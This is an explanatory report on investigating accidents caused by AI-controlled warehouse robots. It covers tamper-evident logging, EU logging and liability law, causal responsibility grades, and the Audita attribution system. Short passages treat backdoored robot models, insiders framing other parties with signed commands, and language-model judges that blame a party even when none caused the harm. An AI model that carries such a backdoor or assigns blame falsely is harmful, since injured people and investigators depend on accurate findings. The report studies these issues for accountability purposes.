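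A Merkle proof shows that an entry is in the log, but it doesn't show that the log is complete. Numbering the entries reveals deletions, but not events that the software never recorded. For example, the log might contain no record that the operator moved the returns shelf.

An investigator might also ask the robot for an explanation. Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues, in *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour*, warn that an explanation produced afterwards need not match the process that led to the action, and that judges may trust a machine's account more than a person's. If a planner writes "the box was dented" after an accident, that sentence is a new output of the model. The subtask it wrote before the accident is better evidence because the robot acted on it.

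### Logging duties in the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. In a warehouse, the deployer is the warehouse operator, and the provider is the company that places the AI system on the market under its own name, often the robot maker. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, unless other laws set a different period.

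These articles do not specify images, random seeds or action chunks, and Article 12 does not mention hash chains. They also do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The amendment also means that Articles 12, 19 and 26 will no longer apply directly to a robot that is high-risk because it falls under EU machinery law. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The EU's list of provisions that the Commission has to reflect includes Articles 12 and 19, but not Article 26.

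In the warehouse, that omission could leave neither company with a duty to keep the log of the action chunks, unless the Commission closes the gap or another law or a contract does. The provider has to keep only the logs under its control, and the VLA runs on a server that the operator owns.

### Which robots count as high-risk

A robot controlled by a large model is high-risk under Article 6(1) only if the AI is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, and an outside body must assess the product's conformity. The July amendment defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

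A VLA that can swing a box into a worker seems to meet this definition. The second condition is harder to judge because the Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment for machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions. If a learned model detects people and decides when the arm must stop, the robot probably qualifies. If ordinary force limits and an emergency stop handle safety instead, the maker can argue that the VLA ensures no safety function. It can also argue that a model with fixed weights does not evolve. A powerful robot with a conventional safety system could therefore fall outside the high-risk rules.

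Other robots can come under the AI Act directly. Articles 12, 19 and 26 still apply in full to robots that are toys or medical devices, provided the product needs outside assessment. Having Wi-Fi does not by itself meet that condition, because the amendment disregards assessments that concern only radio interference and similar risks. A warehouse robot that an employer uses to evaluate workers' performance could also be high-risk under Annex III, even if it never touches anyone.

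### What the Machinery Regulation requires from January 2027

Some logging duties will arrive sooner. The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), it is now the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. It puts the duties on the manufacturer, which must build the machine so that it can keep these records:

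| Record | Machines concerned | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after the sale | Machines with such software | Five years after the upload |
| Data on safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems | Machines with self-evolving behaviour that operate with some autonomy | One year after collection |

The machine must also collect evidence of legitimate and illegitimate changes to its software. In the warehouse, these records could show that someone replaced the software that controls the force limits the night before the accident. They might not include the planner's instruction or the VLA's action chunks, since neither has to be part of the safety system.

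The records kept under both retention duties serve only to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies with the Regulation's safety requirements. Neither duty gives an injured worker a right to see them. The Regulation also excludes most electrical household appliances, so a robot vacuum need not keep these logs, and makers of home humanoids may claim the same exclusion.

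### How cars record a crash

All new cars and vans sold in the EU since July 2024 must have an event data recorder. Around the time of a collision, it stores the car's speed, braking, position and tilt, and the state of its safety systems. The driver cannot switch it off. The United States doesn't require passenger cars to have one, but it regulates what the recorders store. In December 2024 the American road safety agency adopted a rule that lengthens the recording before a crash from 5 to 20 seconds.

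A five-second recording would capture the arm's last movements but could miss the decision behind them. In He's measurements, GPT-6 Astra took up to 48 seconds to answer a request, and the worker might have given the original instruction ten minutes earlier. A robot therefore needs a longer log of instructions, subtasks and version changes in addition to a short video buffer.

Cars with approved automated lane-keeping offer a closer parallel. A UN regulation requires them to keep a second record of when the system switched on, prompted the driver to take over, or was overridden by the driver's steering. This record shows whether the driver or the system was in control, and the same question arises when a remote helper hands the arm back to a VLA. The public appears to support such requirements. Salvini and colleagues cite a survey in which 73% of respondents wanted a ban on driving software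 that cannot recall a collision.

European car recorders must store their data anonymously, without identifying the vehicle or its owner. Authorities can use the data only for accident research and analysis. A robot's record can't be anonymous in the same way if it has to show whose hand was near the shelf.

### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Storing a robot's commands costs little. If each action consists of seven 4-byte numbers, a chunk of 50 actions takes up 1,400 bytes. At two chunks a second, an eight-hour shift produces about 81 megabytes, compared with 18 gigabytes from one camera. The robot can therefore keep all the commands and overwrite most of the video. The engineering work of getting six organisations to use the same identifiers and synchronise their clocks is likely to cost more than the storage.

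The privacy objection is stronger, because companies can reuse a safety record for other purposes. In *The Robot Is Not the Problem*, an opinion paper from the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, the energy consultant Mothusi Pahl writes that General Motors passed records of customers' driving to data brokers. Insurers then used the data to set prices, and some drivers found out only when their premiums rose. Similarly, an employer could use a robot's video to discipline staff for taking long breaks.

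A tamper-evident log can hold only the hash of each video recording, while the recording itself stays in separate storage. The operator can then delete routine recordings without breaking the log's hash chain. If a copy of a deleted recording surfaces later, the hash shows whether it is genuine, but nobody can reconstruct the recording from the hash.

A model provider may refuse to reveal the model's weights or the hidden instructions it gives the planner. It can still publish their hashes, which commit it to one version without disclosing the contents. Merkle proofs let the provider disclose the log entry about the accident and keep the rest private. The provider should add a random number to each entry before hashing, since an outsider could otherwise guess a short neighbouring entry and check the guess against its hash. But testing how the model behaves requires access to the model itself,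 not just its hash, perhaps for an independent expert bound to secrecy.

### Records held by the party under suspicion

Signatures and witnesses can stop a robot maker from rewriting a log, but they can't make it hand the log over. Winfield and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a family whose care robot had failed would depend entirely on the maker's goodwill. Salvini and colleagues add that investigators may need the manufacturer's help to interpret the data, even when it is a party to the lawsuit. They also note that Apple and Amazon each refused to help the authorities access data on a customer's device, citing privacy or free speech.

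Aviation offers only a partial answer. Its investigators work separately from those who assign blame, and the rules restrict the use of their evidence in legal claims so that staff speak openly. But an injured warehouse worker needs that evidence to make a claim. One compromise would protect what staff tell a safety investigator while giving everyone with a legal interest in the accident access to the robot's log.

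Pahl advises operators to state in the contract who owns the robot's operating record, where it is stored and who may see it. The warehouse operator could demand a live copy of every log, and EU law already gives it, as the user, some access to the robot's data. But the operator moved the shelf and may also be at fault. The worker has no contract with any of the companies and would have to rely on an independent holder of the record or a court order for disclosure.

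A witness would still be useful if a company claimed that the record no longer existed. The roots would show that the company had a log up to the minute of the accident, and a missing stretch would be evidence that someone had lost or withheld it. Investigators would still not know what the robot did during that stretch.

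## Working out which party caused a failure

A sound log of the warehouse accident would list every instruction, action chunk and override, but an investigator would still have to decide which of them contributed to the accident. Attribution means working out which party's act or omission caused an outcome, and to what degree. The usual starting point in law is the "but-for" test. An act passes the test if the injury would not have happened without it, a relation philosophers call counterfactual dependence. The test settles the cause of many accidents, but it can fail when several parties send commands to the same robot.

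### Where the search for one culprit fails

Suppose the planner and the remote human helper each order a fast swing of the robot's arm, and either order alone would have injured the worker. If one order had not been given, the other would still have caused the injury, so neither party counts as a cause under the but-for test.

The test also fails when one cause pre-empts another by taking effect first. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses the example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so under the test Suzy's throw is not a cause, even though her rock broke the bottle.

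An omission can pass the but-for test, but investigators can easily overlook it because logs mainly list what people and programs did. A supervisor who should have stopped the arm but did nothing may leave no entry.

The but-for test can correctly identify more than one cause. If an injury required both a bad command and a disabled speed limit, both pass the test, and an investigator who may name only one party must leave out a real cause.

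### A definition that handles these cases

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl have proposed several definitions of an actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular event. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls these by far the most influential accounts, although dozens of papers have tried to improve on them. The version in Halpern's 2015 paper is called the modified Halpern–Pearl definition.

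The investigator first writes a causal model, which is a list of variables, such as "the planner sent the command", with equations for how each depends on the others. X is the set of events under test. W is a set of other facts that the investigator holds fixed at the values they actually had. X is an actual cause of the harm if it meets three conditions:

1. The events in X and the harm both happened.
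2. For some choice of W, changing X while holding W fixed would have prevented the harm.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

If X is a single event and W is empty, this is the but-for test. For Suzy, X is her throw and W is the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove her throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause under any choice of W, because Suzy's rock shatters the bottle whatever he does.

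Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) added degrees to this all-or-nothing idea. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every winning vote is decisive and has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each vote's degree of responsibility is 1/6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives a degree of 1/501 for a vote of 1001–0.

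Du and Chen express the degree for the modified definition as ρ = 1/(|X| + |W|), where |X| is the number of events in the cause and |W| is the number of facts held fixed. A party whose actions belong to several causes receives the highest of their degrees, or 0 if its actions belong to none.

### Four versions of the warehouse accident

In this table, H stands for the injury, ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or".

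| What happened | When the injury occurs | Smallest causes | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hosted planner sends a bad command, C, and the integrator has disabled the speed limit, D | H = C ∧ D | {C} and {D} | Model provider 1, integrator 1 |
| The planner sends C₁ and the remote helper sends C₂, and either is enough | H = C₁ ∨ C₂ | {C₁, C₂} | Model provider 1/2, helper 1/2 |
| The planner's command expires and the site server discards it, then the helper's command, C₂, injures the worker | H = C₂ | {C₂} | Model provider 0, helper 1 |
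| The planner sends an ordinary command, C, a worker walks in, and the operator's monitoring program fails to send the required halt, N | H = C ∧ N | {C} and {N} | Model provider 1, operator 1 |

When either command alone is enough to cause the injury, removing only one doesn't prevent it. The smallest change that prevents the injury removes both, so X contains two events, W is empty, and each party's grade is 1/(2 + 0) = 1/2. When the planner's command expires, it plays no part in the injury, though the model provider may still have done something wrong by sending it. The missing halt counts as a separate event and receives the same grade as the ordinary command, although only the operator neglected a duty.

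A court cannot use these grades directly as shares of the damages, because the shares must total 100%. The grades add up to 2 when the bad command and the disabled limit were both necessary, and to 6 for the winning voters in a 6–5 election. Courts also consider fault when dividing compensation, and the grades do not measure it.

The grades also don't account for what each party knew. A separate measure, the degree of blame, is the responsibility a party could expect to bear given what it knew. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) illustrates it with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet. None of them knows who has it. That marksman's responsibility for the death is 1 and the others' is 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, if the operator reasonably believed that moving the returns shelf had a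 2% chance of causing an injury for which it would be fully responsible, its degree of blame would be 0.02, even if its responsibility turned out to be 1.

A grade also depends on who draws up the causal model. Halpern discusses a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match could have started alone. In the basic model, both are parts of one cause, so each gets a grade of 1/2. If the investigator adds a variable for "the match alone started the fire", lightning becomes the only cause and the arsonist's grade drops to 0. Halpern considers this useful because the added variable reflects an interest in the lightning's role. In a dispute between six companies, each would want a model that favours its own case.

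### Language-model judges

Most research on attributing failures in AI systems concerns teams of software agents, and much of it uses a language model as a judge. The judge identifies the responsible agent and step from the log of a failed task. The standard test is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs, in which the judge must find the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. According to Du and Chen, the best judges in the original study identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%.

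Results have improved since then. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on the two parts of Who&When, one with runs from automatically generated agent teams and one with runs from hand-crafted teams. The table shows how often each method ranked the correct step first.

| Method | Automatically generated teams | Hand-crafted teams |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, judging step by step | 31.99% | 18.97% |
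| CHIEF, which turns the log into a graph of causes | 39.78% | 24.14% |
| ReCast, trained on a language model's internal signals | 45.43% | 33.33% |

CHIEF's figures come from a rerun with DeepSeek V4 Flash and are lower than the 52.00% and 29.31% first published, so the choice of model matters. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces how an error spreads through later steps and reports step accuracy above the previous best by 4.40 points for automatically generated teams and 3.45 points for hand-crafted ones. Still, the best method in Jin and colleagues' comparison missed the correct step in two-thirds of the runs by hand-crafted teams.

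ReCast scored much higher, 91.42%, on *Who&When Pro*, a newer benchmark of 12,326 failed runs, after training on other runs from the same benchmark. Each failed run replays the start of a successful run exactly and then introduces one error, so every failure has one known origin. A real accident provides neither a single known origin nor such closely matched training runs. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) criticises benchmarks that treat attribution as a rigid labelling task, and proposes one that accepts several experts' answers and records their reasons.

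A more basic problem is that a judge that only reads the log cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. If the planner wrote "work quickly" just before the collision, a judge might blame that phrase, although the planner may write it before every task. To find out, someone has to restore the system to an earlier moment, change only the suspected cause and let the system continue. Liao and colleagues' method uses a language model to estimate what would have happened if a step had been correct, but it does not rerun the system.

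Some methods run software during investigation or training. *AgenTracer* built its training data by replaying failed runs with changes and by inserting faults into successful ones. *Verifying the Verifiers* let judges execute code and run tests to decide whether an agent or a defective task had caused a failure in software engineering. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, its best judge scored 0.833 against human experts, while the experts scored 0.929 among themselves. Weaker models tended to attribute the agent's mistakes to the task. An operator using a weaker judge might therefore wrongly blame the instruction instead of the robot's model.

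### Finding a faulty skill in a robot's model

Methods for diagnosing failures in embodied models mostly try to identify which ability failed. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) presents CanTest, which tests agents that navigate by following natural-language instructions. It checks the agent's perception, memory, planning and decisions at each step, determines which errors led to the failure, and treats the earliest of those as the source.

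*HumanCLAW* (2026) uses fixed rules to classify failures in the logs of vision-language models that control a simulated human body. The rules record a failure to find the target if the model never recognised it, a navigation failure if the model found it but did not stop within 0.2 metres of it, and an interaction failure if the model reached a seat but could not sit down. Anyone with the logs can apply the rules and get the same labels.

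Both methods identify which ability or stage of a task failed, but not which party was responsible. Neither was built for VLAs that steer a robot arm. In the warehouse, a perception error could come from a dirty lens that the operator should have cleaned, a camera that the integrator mounted badly, or a gap in the provider's training data. An engineer could use the diagnosis to decide where to look, but an investigator would still need the maintenance records, model versions and contracts to identify who was responsible.

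### How Audita connects causes to parties

Audita, a system published by Du and Chen of Duke University in August 2026, is designed to produce a finding about each party. It combines a tamper-evident record with the grades described above. Every message includes its author, its content, the earlier messages that prompted it, its intended effect, and a signature. If the remote helper steers the arm because the robot asked for help, the helper's command must cite that request. The citation is the helper's own statement of what prompted the command, so the investigator does not have to infer it from the order of events.

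The investigation starts from a precisely defined outcome, such as a person and a robot coming closer than 0.5 metres. Audita follows the citations backwards to collect every message that could have contributed. A "production gate" then removes commands whose intended effect never happened or never contributed to the outcome. This speeds up the analysis and can also change the grades. In the rock-throwing example, the formula alone gives Suzy 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, because one fact has to be held fixed. If the gate first removes Billy's ineffective throw from the model, W is empty and Suzy's grade is 1.

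Audita grades the remaining messages and tests each proposed cause by replaying the events without it. It reports the cause only if removing it lowers the risk of the outcome by at least a margin chosen in advance. It labels a party a conduit if that party only passed on someone else's command faithfully.

The final verdict has four parts, taken from the law of negligence: duty, breach, causation and harm. For the missing halt, the operator breached its duty to stop the arm when a person entered, and its causation grade is 1. The model provider's grade is also 1, but it breached no duty because its command was within the rules. The harm is the worker's injury and its severity. The same format can describe a party that broke a rule without affecting the outcome. Du and Chen intend the verdict to inform courts and insurers, not to divide liability between the parties.

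### What Du and Chen prove

The proofs concern attackers who forge or delete records, and insiders who sign harmful commands with their own valid keys. Under the assumptions discussed below, Du and Chen prove these results:

- **Obeying the rules protects a party from a finding of culpability.** Audita finds a party culpable only if its own signed messages, or its own failure to send a required one, breached a registered duty.
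- **Framing leaves evidence.** An insider can make an innocent party's message a real cause, for example by arranging to do something harmful only after receiving it. Audita can then identify which insider's departures from expected behaviour created that dependence, and grade them. A further theorem protects this analysis against attempts to blame yet another innocent party.
- **Deleting evidence doesn't prove innocence.** Audita reports a range of possible grades when messages are missing. A deletion can widen the range, but it can't bring the upper end below the grade that the full record had established.
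- **The record can't reveal every mistake.** A party can follow all its duties and still make an honest error. No rule based only on the record can clear all such parties and also condemn everyone whose wrong answer caused harm.

The protection for rule-followers can disadvantage injured people. If a worker is seriously injured because a VLA misjudged a distance, but the VLA's provider followed every registered duty, Audita will report the provider as a cause but not as culpable. Audita could then find no party culpable, unless the registered duties include building a model that judges distances well enough.

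### How well it worked in tests

Du and Chen first tested Audita on a team of language models solving school mathematics problems. A planner divided up the work, three solvers produced answers, an aggregator combined them and a verifier checked the result. The researchers inserted faults into three sets of 480 cases. They scored each method by the total difference between its grades and the correct ones, so 0 is a perfect score.

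| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 0.589 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley values, which average each agent's contribution over possible groups | 0.223 |
| Audita, with access to the correct answer | 0.170 |
| Audita, without the correct answer | 0.159 |

In most failures, a solver made the error and the aggregator let it through, despite having a duty that would have prevented the failure. Du and Chen report that 95 to 98% of failures were joint in this way, but their counts (56 of 57, 43 of 47 and 39 of 41) give 91 to 98%. Either range supports their point that naming only one party would leave out a cause in nearly every case.

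The comparison favours Audita because the correct grades follow the same ideas of duty and causation that Audita uses. The judge could return only one name, so even a better model could not have reported a shared cause. The judge was also Qwen2.5-72B, an open model far behind the leading ones of late 2026. With the smallest model in the tests, Shapley values were more accurate than Audita (an error of 0.041 against 0.111).

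The second test, CulpaBench, contains more than 1,000 simulated incidents in a facility with several robots. Audita's error was zero on all five main types of incident, including shared causes, pre-emption and omissions. The three kinds of language-model judge had average errors between 0.303 and 0.343. In 300 accidents that no party had caused, Audita named nobody, while the judges always named someone, even though their instructions allowed "none" as an answer.

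A separate program calculated the correct grades, so the perfect score is good evidence that Audita applies its definition correctly. It can't show that the definition matches what a court or an injured worker would consider fair. Du and Chen did not test Audita on physical robots.

The researchers based CulpaBench on 42 public records of robot accidents. In 11 of these, someone had omitted a safeguard, and in seven more, a machine started unexpectedly during maintenance. None of the 42 records involved two causes that were each sufficient, which is the problem from legal theory that the grade of 1/2 addresses. Omissions deserve more attention in practice. In 74 simulated accidents where nobody had sent the halt required before maintenance, Audita identified the omission every time. The judges blamed an innocent party in 67 to 100% of runs, unless the researchers listed the party that should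 have sent the halt as a candidate.

Du and Chen also attacked the records. Forged messages did not change Audita's results, but they framed an innocent party in all 450 trials on an unsigned copy of the same records. In all 600 incidents with a malicious insider, the insider raised the innocent party's causation grade to 1, but Audita never found that party culpable.

### What it costs

Each signed message adds only 393 bytes, so a robot that receives two action chunks a second would add about 23 megabytes in an eight-hour shift. Computing time is a bigger constraint than storage, because it roughly doubles with each additional command that might have contributed to the failure. Audita took 0.92 seconds for eight commands, 15 seconds for 12 and 62.1 seconds for 14. If the doubling continued, 20 commands would take about an hour and 30 about 47 days.

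The warehouse robot receives 120 chunks in a minute. Audita can combine one author's messages when they only have an effect together, which would help if the VLA's chunks all served one subtask. Otherwise, an investigator might have to limit the analysis to a few seconds or a few decisions, and the other parties could dispute that choice.

### Rerunning pinned and hosted systems

Exact replay requires a pinned stack, a system that can be rerun with the same weights, settings, software versions and random numbers. Du and Chen also require the server to process one replay at a time, because a graphics processor that handles several requests together may add numbers in a different order, and the tiny rounding differences can change the model's output. Shared robot servers save money by batching requests in this way. A site server that batches requests from 20 robots may therefore be unable to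 reproduce one robot's output exactly, even if the operator owns the server and has kept every weight.

Saving the random seed may not be enough to reproduce a run either. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated software environment where tools failed at random. They saved 24 states in the middle of runs and restored each one several times with the correct seed. The restored copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files did not include how many random numbers the program had already used. Once they restored that count too, all 24 states matched. The final result was the same in every case, so an investigator who compared only final results would have missed the mismatch.

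In a hosted stack, the provider controls the model and software, so reruns may differ. In a small trial, Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to a hosted model with the same seed, and none of the four answers they could compare matched the original. When they used a server they controlled, all 34 answers matched. They could not tell which part of the hosted service caused the difference.

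For hosted systems, Du and Chen use statistics instead of exact replay. The investigator makes *n* reruns with the suspected command and *n* without it, then compares the fractions that end in injury, *q*₀ with the command and *q*₁ without it. Audita reports the command as a cause only if *q*₀ − *q*₁ ≥ δ + 2ε, where δ is the smallest reduction in risk that counts, ε = √(ln(4/α)/(2*n*)), and α is the accepted probability of a false report.

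With α at 5% and 100 reruns of each kind, 2ε is about 0.30, so the observed risk must fall by at least 30 percentage points plus δ. A command that raised the risk of injury by 20 points would usually go unreported. Reducing 2ε to 0.10 requires 877 reruns of each kind. Audita also reports how closely the replayed actions match the recorded ones, because a large mismatch suggests that the provider's system has changed since the accident.

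This rule protects companies from false accusations, but it also gives an advantage to model providers whose systems are hard to rerun. The operator could reduce that advantage by requiring the provider to deposit a copy of each model version with an independent party. The copy would still have to reproduce the outputs that the provider's busy servers sent to the robot.

Nobody can safely rerun the physical part of the accident, so the investigator has to simulate the arm, the torn box and the worker's movements. In CulpaBench, the accident happened in the simulation itself, so the simulation is accurate by definition. For a real accident, an error in the simulated weight of the box or friction of the floor could change the answer, even if every model is pinned.

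### What passes outside the recorded messages

Audita can clear a party completely only if the parties influence one another solely through recorded messages. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination between parties outside the record, Audita missed responsibility amounting to 0.157 on its scale, but it did not assign too much responsibility to any party in any of 1,200 incidents.

Robots constantly affect one another through their surroundings. One robot might leave a pallet in an aisle, and a second robot's VLA might swing the arm wide to avoid it. No message passes between the robots, so the second robot's command has none to cite. The operator's decision to move the returns shelf is similar. The record contains no message about the shelf, so Audita could trace the collision to the VLA's command and give the operator a grade of 0.

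The operator could reduce this gap by requiring staff and robots to record changes to the site as signed messages. Failing to report that the shelf had moved would then count as an omission. This rule works for shelves and pallets, but it can't cover every wet patch, shadow or person who steps into an aisle.

Du and Chen also assume that nobody steals a signing key. If an intruder signs commands with a robot's genuine key, Audita could blame the wrong party, and the theorem that protects parties who follow the rules would not apply. Evidence of the break-in would have to come from outside the signed messages.

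Even with perfect records and secure keys, the finding of culpability depends on the duties the parties registered before the accident. When Du and Chen kept the causes the same and changed only the standard of duty, the finding changed in 69.8% of cases. If a model provider drafts the register and gives the operator a duty to inspect every planned movement, the operator could breach that duty hundreds of times a day. An independent safety expert should therefore review the register before the robot starts work, and the operator should check that its staff can carry out every duty assigned to them.

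## Who answers in law when a robot causes harm

Audita's register of duties binds only the parties who agreed to it. A court would decide the warehouse worker's claim under the general law of negligence, product liability and contract. These differ in what the worker has to prove and whom the worker can sue.

### Negligence, product liability and contract

| Legal basis | What the claimant must show | Example from the warehouse |
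|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the harm | A visiting driver whom the robot hits sues the operator for moving the shelf without warning |
| Strict product liability | A defect in the product caused the harm | The injured worker sues the robot maker, which may have been careful and still be liable |
| Contract | The other party broke a promise and caused a loss | The operator sues the model provider for changing the planner without the agreed notice |

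A VLA can make a dangerous mistake even if its provider trained and tested it with reasonable care. An injured worker would then have no negligence claim against the provider. The but-for test fails when two orders would each have been enough to cause an injury, so some legal scholars use the NESS test instead. Under this test, an act is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Du and Chen prove that Audita's method agrees with the NESS test for every type of incident they simulated.

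In Germany and almost every American state, accident insurance pays for workplace injuries regardless of fault, and in return employees generally cannot sue their employers for negligence. The employer in this example is the operator, so the worker's most useful claims are against the companies that supplied the robot and its software.

### The new EU directive and late national laws

The EU has had strict liability for defective products since 1985. Its new rules, in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The directive originally covered products placed on the market after 9 December, and the old rules cover only those placed on the market before that date, so neither would have covered a robot first sold on 9 December. A correction in May 2026 closed this gap. A robot sold in 2025 generally stays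 under the old rules even if it injures someone in 2030.

EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, three countries had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 had draft laws and 12 had not published drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany's parliament passed its law in October (press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Sweden's bill would apply only from 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). On 4 December, Januschewsky reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

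These delays matter because an injured person normally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. If a robot sold in Austria in mid-December injures someone before the new law applies, the court has to interpret existing Austrian law in line with the directive, as far as the wording of the Austrian law allows. The injured person might also be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay.

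The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and data. It excludes property used only for business and data used even partly for business. The worker could therefore claim for an injured arm and a broken private phone, but the operator would have to rely on contract or other national law to recover the value of crushed stock. National laws can't cap compensation, and Januschewsky notes that the directive removes the €500 deduction for property damage.

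### Which companies count as manufacturers

The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) explain its purpose and guide courts. They class software as a product whether it runs on a device or customers use it through the cloud. The providers of the VLA and the hosted planner can therefore both be manufacturers.

A "related service" is a digital service without which a product could not perform one of its functions. The directive treats it as a component. The warehouse robot's speech-recognition service closely resembles one example in the recitals, a voice assistant for controlling a product.

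The robot maker is liable for a defective component if it supplied or integrated the component, or authorised or consented to someone else doing so. If it sells the robot with a planner included, it is liable for the planner's defects alongside the planner's provider. If the operator instead rents a different planner and connects it through an open interface, the robot maker can deny responsibility for that planner, because offering a technical connection or recommending a brand doesn't count as consent. The worker could still sue the planner's provider, because its software is a product in its own right.

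| Party | Likely position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Robot maker | Liable for the robot and for defective components within its control |
| Model provider | Liable for a defective model, unless it proves that the defect came from the finished system's design or from instructions given by that system's manufacturer |
| Integrator | Liable as a manufacturer if it sells the system under its own name, or substantially modifies the robot outside the maker's control and then supplies it or puts it into service |
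| Cloud company | Unclear: the directive does not cover services as such, but hosting could fit the wording of "related service" |
| Operator | Usually not liable as a mere user, but can become a manufacturer by building or substantially modifying a robot |
| Remote human helper | A steering mistake is a matter for negligence law, unless defective software caused it |

Product safety law mainly determines whether the integrator's fine-tuning is a substantial modification. Where that law sets no threshold, fine-tuning qualifies only if it changes the robot's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes the hazard or increases the risk. Retraining the robot to carry open containers of acid might qualify, but teaching it to recognise dented boxes probably would not if the maker had planned for such training. An integrator that has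 substantially modified the robot can still avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in a part its changes did not affect.

If a robot's maker is outside the EU, the worker can also sue the importer or the maker's authorised representative. If neither exists in the EU, the worker can sue the company that handled storage and shipping. A distributor becomes liable if no responsible company in the EU can be identified and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.

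These rules are harder to apply to a hosted model. An American provider may sell access directly to a European warehouse, so no separate company acts as importer. The AI Act requires most foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint an EU representative. Courts have not yet decided whether that representative also counts as an authorised representative for product liability.

When a free model is published outside any commercial activity, the company that builds it into a robot and sells the robot is responsible for the model, as under the Cyber Resilience Act.

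### Defects that appear after the sale

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, which includes use by a worker whose concentration lapses. They also consider connected products, any ability to learn after the sale and cybersecurity requirements. A warning in the manual can't make an otherwise defective robot safe.

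This test weakens the model provider's argument about the returns shelf. Warehouse operators move shelves, so a model that fails when a shelf is moved by a metre may well be defective, even if the operator should also have warned the integrator. A robot that becomes dangerous when it loses its connection can be defective too, although its maker isn't liable for faults in the internet service. A local fallback therefore reduces the maker's legal risk as well as the danger to people around the robot.

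A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the sale. It can't use this defence if the defect was caused by software, related services, substantial modifications or missing safety updates within its control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, so being able to update robots through a fleet server extends its liability.

If an update six months after the sale makes a robot misjudge distances, the maker is responsible for the defect. The maker can also be liable if an intruder exploits a flaw for which it supplied no security update, and the intruder's crime does not reduce what the maker owes the injured person.

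The operator holds updates until the acceptance tests are complete. If the maker had supplied a security update that the operator had not installed, the maker could argue that the missing update was beyond its control. That argument would not help if the robot was already defective when it was sold. The directive does not require updates, but the Cyber Resilience Act will.

Manufacturers have another defence if even the most advanced scientific knowledge could not have revealed the defect while the product was under their control. A robot maker that unknowingly used a VLA with a backdoor might rely on this defence. Experiments such as INFUSE show that these backdoors are a known danger, but a court would still have to decide whether anyone could have found the one in that VLA. Countries may exclude the defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to do so, while Germany will keep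 the defence except for genetic engineering products.

An injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and which company could be liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product entered the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. An update that substantially modifies the robot restarts the ten-year period. A company that keeps logs for only six months may have deleted them long before these deadlines.

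### How the worker can obtain evidence

The worker first has to give the court enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as a medical report and a colleague's account of the collision. The court must then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can require the company to present complicated data in an understandable form, and under the recitals, the evidence includes documents that the company has to compile for the purpose. A robot maker could therefore have to turn its encrypted logs into a readable timeline. The court can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees the documents or attends the hearing.

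The worker must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive provides several presumptions:

| What the court has established | What it presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
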